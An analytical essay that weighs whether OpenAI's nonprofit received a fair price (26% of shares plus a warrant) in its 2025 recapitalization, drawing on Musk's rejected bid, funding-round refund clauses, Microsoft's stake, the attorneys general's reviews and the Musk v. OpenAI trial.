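*OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published on behalf of an unnamed contributor, uses a simple example to show that a smaller percentage can be worth more than a larger one if leaving the nonprofit structure creates value. Suppose a company is worth $30 billion under an awkward nonprofit structure and would be worth $100 billion outside it. A buyer offers the nonprofit 40% of the new shares. The nonprofit swaps a $30 billion asset for $40 billion in shares, the other owners get $60 billion, and everyone is better off.

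OpenAI made a similar case. Its lawyers told California's attorney general that the company's unusual governance had put off many potential investors, and Taylor wrote that the recapitalization would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said more capital would also make it easier to buy other companies.

With Levine's caps and a payout that is certain, 26% would be a fair price if the old company were worth about a fifth less, $400 billion instead of $500 billion. If the payout could be either $200 billion or $1.4 trillion, with the odds given earlier, the old structure must have reduced both amounts by about 43% for 26% to be fair. In the scenario with a one-in-ten chance of $4.1 trillion, the reduction must be about 62%.

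The usual control premium of 20% to 40% is a rough guide to what is realistic. If investors would pay that much more for a company free of the nonprofit's control, then that control reduces the company's value by about 17% to 29%. If the payout were certain, a premium of about 25% or more would justify the price, but in the two uncertain cases even 40% would not. This range is also generous to OpenAI, because the nonprofit kept much of its control. *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* guessed that the difference in 2024 was "maybe not too much", although its invented example has the company losing 70% of its value.

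Investors' eagerness for the change is weak evidence that it created value, because they would have pushed for it whether or not it did. When OpenAI lifted the caps, investors' shares became more valuable partly because the nonprofit lost its claim on the same profits. That part of their gain was a transfer from the nonprofit. The change creates value only if the company earns more as a result, for instance by buying computing power it couldn't otherwise afford. Lifting the caps only for new investors, as Mowshowitz suggested, might also have brought in much of the extra funding.

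Even if the conversion created a lot of value, the question of who should get it remains. In Alexander's example, the nonprofit receives only $10 billion of the $70 billion gain. Any stake above 30% would leave the nonprofit better off, and a 65% stake would give it half the gain. An independent seller whose consent was essential would have asked for a large share of the gain.

Microsoft could also hold out for better terms. It could veto changes to its profit rights, according to Holmes, Drew and Koehn in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits*, and those rights lowered the value of newer investors' shares. Microsoft therefore had a claim to part of any value the conversion added. But the nonprofit had no reason to accept less than its old claim was worth, and a fair price was higher if the conversion added value.

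## What bids, funding rounds and official reviews show

A real offer is usually better evidence of a price than a model, and the nonprofit received one eight months before the recapitalization.

### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

On February 10, 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which would have given them control of the company. Musk had helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. When he made the bid, he owned a competitor, xAI, and was suing to stop OpenAI's restructuring. The board unanimously rejected the offer on February 14. Taylor, its chair, said OpenAI was "not for sale" and called the bid an attempt by Musk to disrupt his competition.

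The board was entitled to refuse the bid, because a charity's directors don't have to sell to the highest bidder if they think that buyer would serve its purpose badly. But after refusing $97.4 billion, they would have struggled to defend a much lower price from anyone else. Press reports at the time put the nonprofit's planned stake at $30 billion to $40 billion.

Musk's offer was 62% of the company's last valuation, $157 billion, which was four months old. Seven weeks after the bid, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest at a valuation of $260 billion, not counting the new money. Musk's offer was 37% of that. The nonprofit eventually received 26% of the shares and a warrant, which together come to about 31% of the company if the warrant is valued as in the nonprofit's tax filing. The nonprofit also kept much of its control, which Musk's group would have taken. The bid is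 therefore strong evidence that the stake planned in early 2025 was too small, but weak evidence against the final deal.

A rival's offer can also be a poor guide to value. Musk stood to gain from delaying OpenAI even if the sale never happened, and his lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the nonprofit stopped its conversion. But they also said his group would consider matching or beating a higher offer, so $97.4 billion may not have been its limit. The group also risked losing OpenAI's staff if it bought the company, since nearly all of them had threatened to leave when the board fired Altman in 2023.

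The bid doesn't seem to have raised the nonprofit's percentage much. In October 2024 the press was already reporting a stake of at least a quarter. The stake's value rose from about $37.5 billion to $130 billion mainly because the company's valuation rose from $157 billion to $500 billion. The nonprofit's gains from that year of negotiation were the warrant and the control it kept.

### The refund clauses

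Investors in two funding rounds agreed to terms that depended on OpenAI restructuring. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank and its partners agreed to invest up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, including the new money. Their investment would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

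These clauses suggest that investors cared about getting rid of the old terms, but they don't show how much investors valued the change. Investors give up very little by asking for a clause like this. It also doesn't distinguish between profits the restructuring would create and profits it would take from the nonprofit.

The threat to leave was weaker than it looks. After SoftBank's round, the 2024 investors' $6.6 billion represented about 3.6% of the company, worth $18 billion at the closing valuation, so they would have wanted a refund only if the company were worth less than about $181 billion under the old structure. SoftBank had less to lose because it was buying at $300 billion, but it too would have done better to pay unless keeping the old structure reduced the company's value to $300 billion or less, a cut of at least 40%. Caps on these investors' returns would raise both dollar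 thresholds somewhat. The usual control premium implies a cut of 17% to 29%. Mowshowitz was therefore probably right that the 2024 investors would not have asked for their money back, but SoftBank's threat was more credible.

The deadlines still put the nonprofit under pressure. Fair market value assumes a seller who can wait, and the recapitalization closed about two months before SoftBank's deadline. The nonprofit was partly responsible for this pressure, because its board controlled the company when the company accepted both clauses.

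### Microsoft's 32.5% and 27%

Mowshowitz expected Microsoft's 32.5% stake to fall to 24%. It fell to 27%, and he suspected that the extra three percentage points came at the nonprofit's expense. His calculation assumes that the 32.5% excluded the nonprofit's share.

The funding rounds suggest that Microsoft's 32.5% already made room for the nonprofit's shares. The 2024 investors bought 4.2% of the company ($6.6 billion out of $157 billion), and SoftBank's group bought 13.3% ($40 billion out of $300 billion). If both rounds diluted Microsoft, its 32.5% would have fallen to 27.0%, which is the stake OpenAI reported. This is a much simpler explanation than Mowshowitz's reading, under which the same two rounds would have left Microsoft with 20%, and it would have needed an unexplained extra seven percentage points, worth $35 billion.

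However, this doesn't rule out a transfer to Microsoft at an earlier step. Microsoft used to own capped profit rights, and someone had to decide how many ordinary shares those rights were worth. That decision produced the 32.5%, and OpenAI has not explained it.

Documents from Musk's lawsuit show that Microsoft was aiming in early 2023 for a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times the investment, which fits the single-digit cap that Altman had described. If $92 billion was the most Microsoft could collect, it did very well to exchange that claim for shares worth $135 billion with no cap.

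But the cap on Microsoft's profits may have been rising. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers told the jury the 2023 deal gave Microsoft a larger stake that grew by 20% a year, which probably refers to the cap. A $92 billion cap growing at that rate would reach about $570 billion after ten years, which is worth $220 billion today at a 10% discount rate. Microsoft would then have given up a larger claim than the planning documents suggest. Levine's fixed total of $272 billion would also be too low, and the nonprofit would have lost less than estimates based on that total imply.

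### The nonprofit's advisers

In late 2024 Taylor promised that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake" in the company. That promise covers the nonprofit's profit rights, but not clearly its control. On the day the deal closed, Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is a reasonable point in the deal's favor, since the residual claim might have paid nothing for decades. But Taylor did not explain how the board had arrived at 26%.

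Outsiders can't check whether the board met Chan Loui's conditions for a fair process. OpenAI doesn't name the board's financial advisers, give their valuation, or say whether they worked only for the nonprofit. It also doesn't say whether Altman, one of the eight directors, took part in the unanimous vote.

Even with good advisers, the nonprofit had nobody whose only job was to get it the highest price. Its directors had also been running the company, and seven of the eight took seats on the company's new board. They were responsible for both the nonprofit's assets and a business that wanted to offer investors as much as possible.

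### What the two states reviewed

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. One of her three stated aims was that the recapitalization should treat the nonprofit fairly, "both financially and in terms of access to OpenAI's technology". A year later she issued a statement of no objection, meaning she would not try to stop the deal.

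The Delaware Department of Justice listed eight commitments that Jennings had obtained. They cover control, the mission, safety, access to technology and notice of future changes, but not the size of the nonprofit's stake. The announcement includes neither a valuation nor Moelis's conclusions. Jennings was able to check the price and presumably found nothing bad enough to object to, but outsiders can't tell whether Moelis considered 26% generous or barely acceptable.

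In his memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit, California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object "in reliance on" several statements by OpenAI, including that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. He added that he was "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's statements and knew of no facts to the contrary. The memorandum gives no value for the stake or the residual claim. A deputy general counsel of one of OpenAI's operating companies signed it for the nonprofit.

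The wording resembles a fairness opinion, a letter in which an investment bank tells a board that a price is acceptable. Bonta may have seen one among OpenAI's documents, but the memorandum doesn't mention one. Such a letter would be limited evidence, because banks usually test whether a price falls within a wide range, not whether the seller could have got more.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta made his agreement conditional on OpenAI having left out no important facts, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had withheld a valuation that put the nonprofit's fair share well above 26%, California would have grounds to reopen the matter. Mowshowitz therefore overstated Bonta's position when he expressed disappointment that both attorneys general had found the nonprofit's compensation adequate.

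### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit was the best chance for a court to examine the price in public. The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk, who had donated $38 million, claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped.

Expert witnesses disagreed before the jury about the price. David Schizer, a witness for Musk, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value to others in both Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 recapitalization, the news site Piedmont Exedra reported. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, denied that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly. According to Local News Matters, he said Schizer had offered some of his opinions without any quantitative analysis. This is a fair criticism of an expert who says a price was too low,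 although OpenAI hasn't published the calculation behind its own price either.

OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out repeatedly that the nonprofit's stake was now worth roughly $200 billion. The Daily Journal reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the nonprofit to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. His objection is that the nonprofit lost its purpose, which a stake of any size would not address.

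On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits. Neither the jury nor the judge therefore decided whether the price was fair. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge, who had already said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

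An appeal is unlikely to produce a ruling on the price. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeal court will consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have realized that OpenAI had changed. Musk first sued before the recapitalization, and the jury's finding concerned how long he had waited to complain about earlier events. If the same three-year limit applied to a complaint about the October 2025 price, it would not run out until October 2028. The attorneys general are the most obvious people to bring such a complaint, but they let the deal go ahead.

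### The stake since the closing

The nonprofit's first tax filing since the recapitalization valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That total includes $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, which are almost certainly the warrant. The New York Times report quoted on Slashdot says these rights are separate from the 26% stake, and the warrant is the only other right to shares that OpenAI has described. A Chinese report on the same filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), calls them warrants.

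The warrant's value helps OpenAI's case because it adds about a fifth to what the nonprofit received. But it also says something about the claim that the nonprofit gave up. The warrant pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold, so it can be worth $26.8 billion only if such a rise is reasonably likely or the warrant covers a great many shares. Suppose it would give the nonprofit another 10% of the company. The futures in which it pays must then account for about $268 billion of the company's present value, which is half of the total. With Levine's fixed caps, the old claim would have collected about 95% of the profits in those futures, worth around $250 billion today. The new shares and the warrant together would collect 36%, or about $96 billion. If the warrant covers another 20% of the company, the figures are $127 billion and $62 billion. (Caps that grew by 20% a year would shrink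 the old claim a great deal, since $272 billion would become more than $4 trillion in 15 years.)

OpenAI's valuation has risen quickly since then. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, and by the time of the trial it was valued at about $852 billion. In November it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it may add up to $9 billion to that round (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

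OpenAI's account of its structure gives the nonprofit's percentage only as of the closing. If the $852 billion includes the money raised in March, the two rounds would have reduced the nonprofit's stake from 26% to about 22%, worth roughly $275 billion without the warrant. Shares issued to employees or used to buy other companies would reduce the stake a little more.

OpenAI's lawyers pointed out in its defense that a charity with about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 now owns one of the largest fortunes in the world. But the $14 million can't have included a market price for the nonprofit's residual claim, so the comparison makes the nonprofit look much poorer before the exchange than it was. And if the nonprofit accepted too few shares, it was underpaid even if those shares later double in value.

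The rise in OpenAI's value would have added more to the old claim than it added to the shares. If the company pays out exactly what it is worth, and new share issues are ignored, a rise from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion increases the nonprofit's loss from $98 billion to $653 billion with Levine's caps. With caps of $1 trillion, the nonprofit is still better off with the shares, but its advantage falls from $130 billion to $75 billion. These later figures don't prove the critics right either, because the exchange had to be fair in October 2025.

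Much of the rise in OpenAI's value probably came from growing demand for AI and not from the recapitalization, so the rise does less to support OpenAI's case. OpenAI's competitors became more valuable too. Investors valued Anthropic, which had no profit caps to remove, at $183 billion in September 2025, and by November 2026 it was hoping for $1.5 trillion in its public offering, Deutscher reports. Still, OpenAI has raised $133 billion since the closing, and it might have raised less under the old terms.
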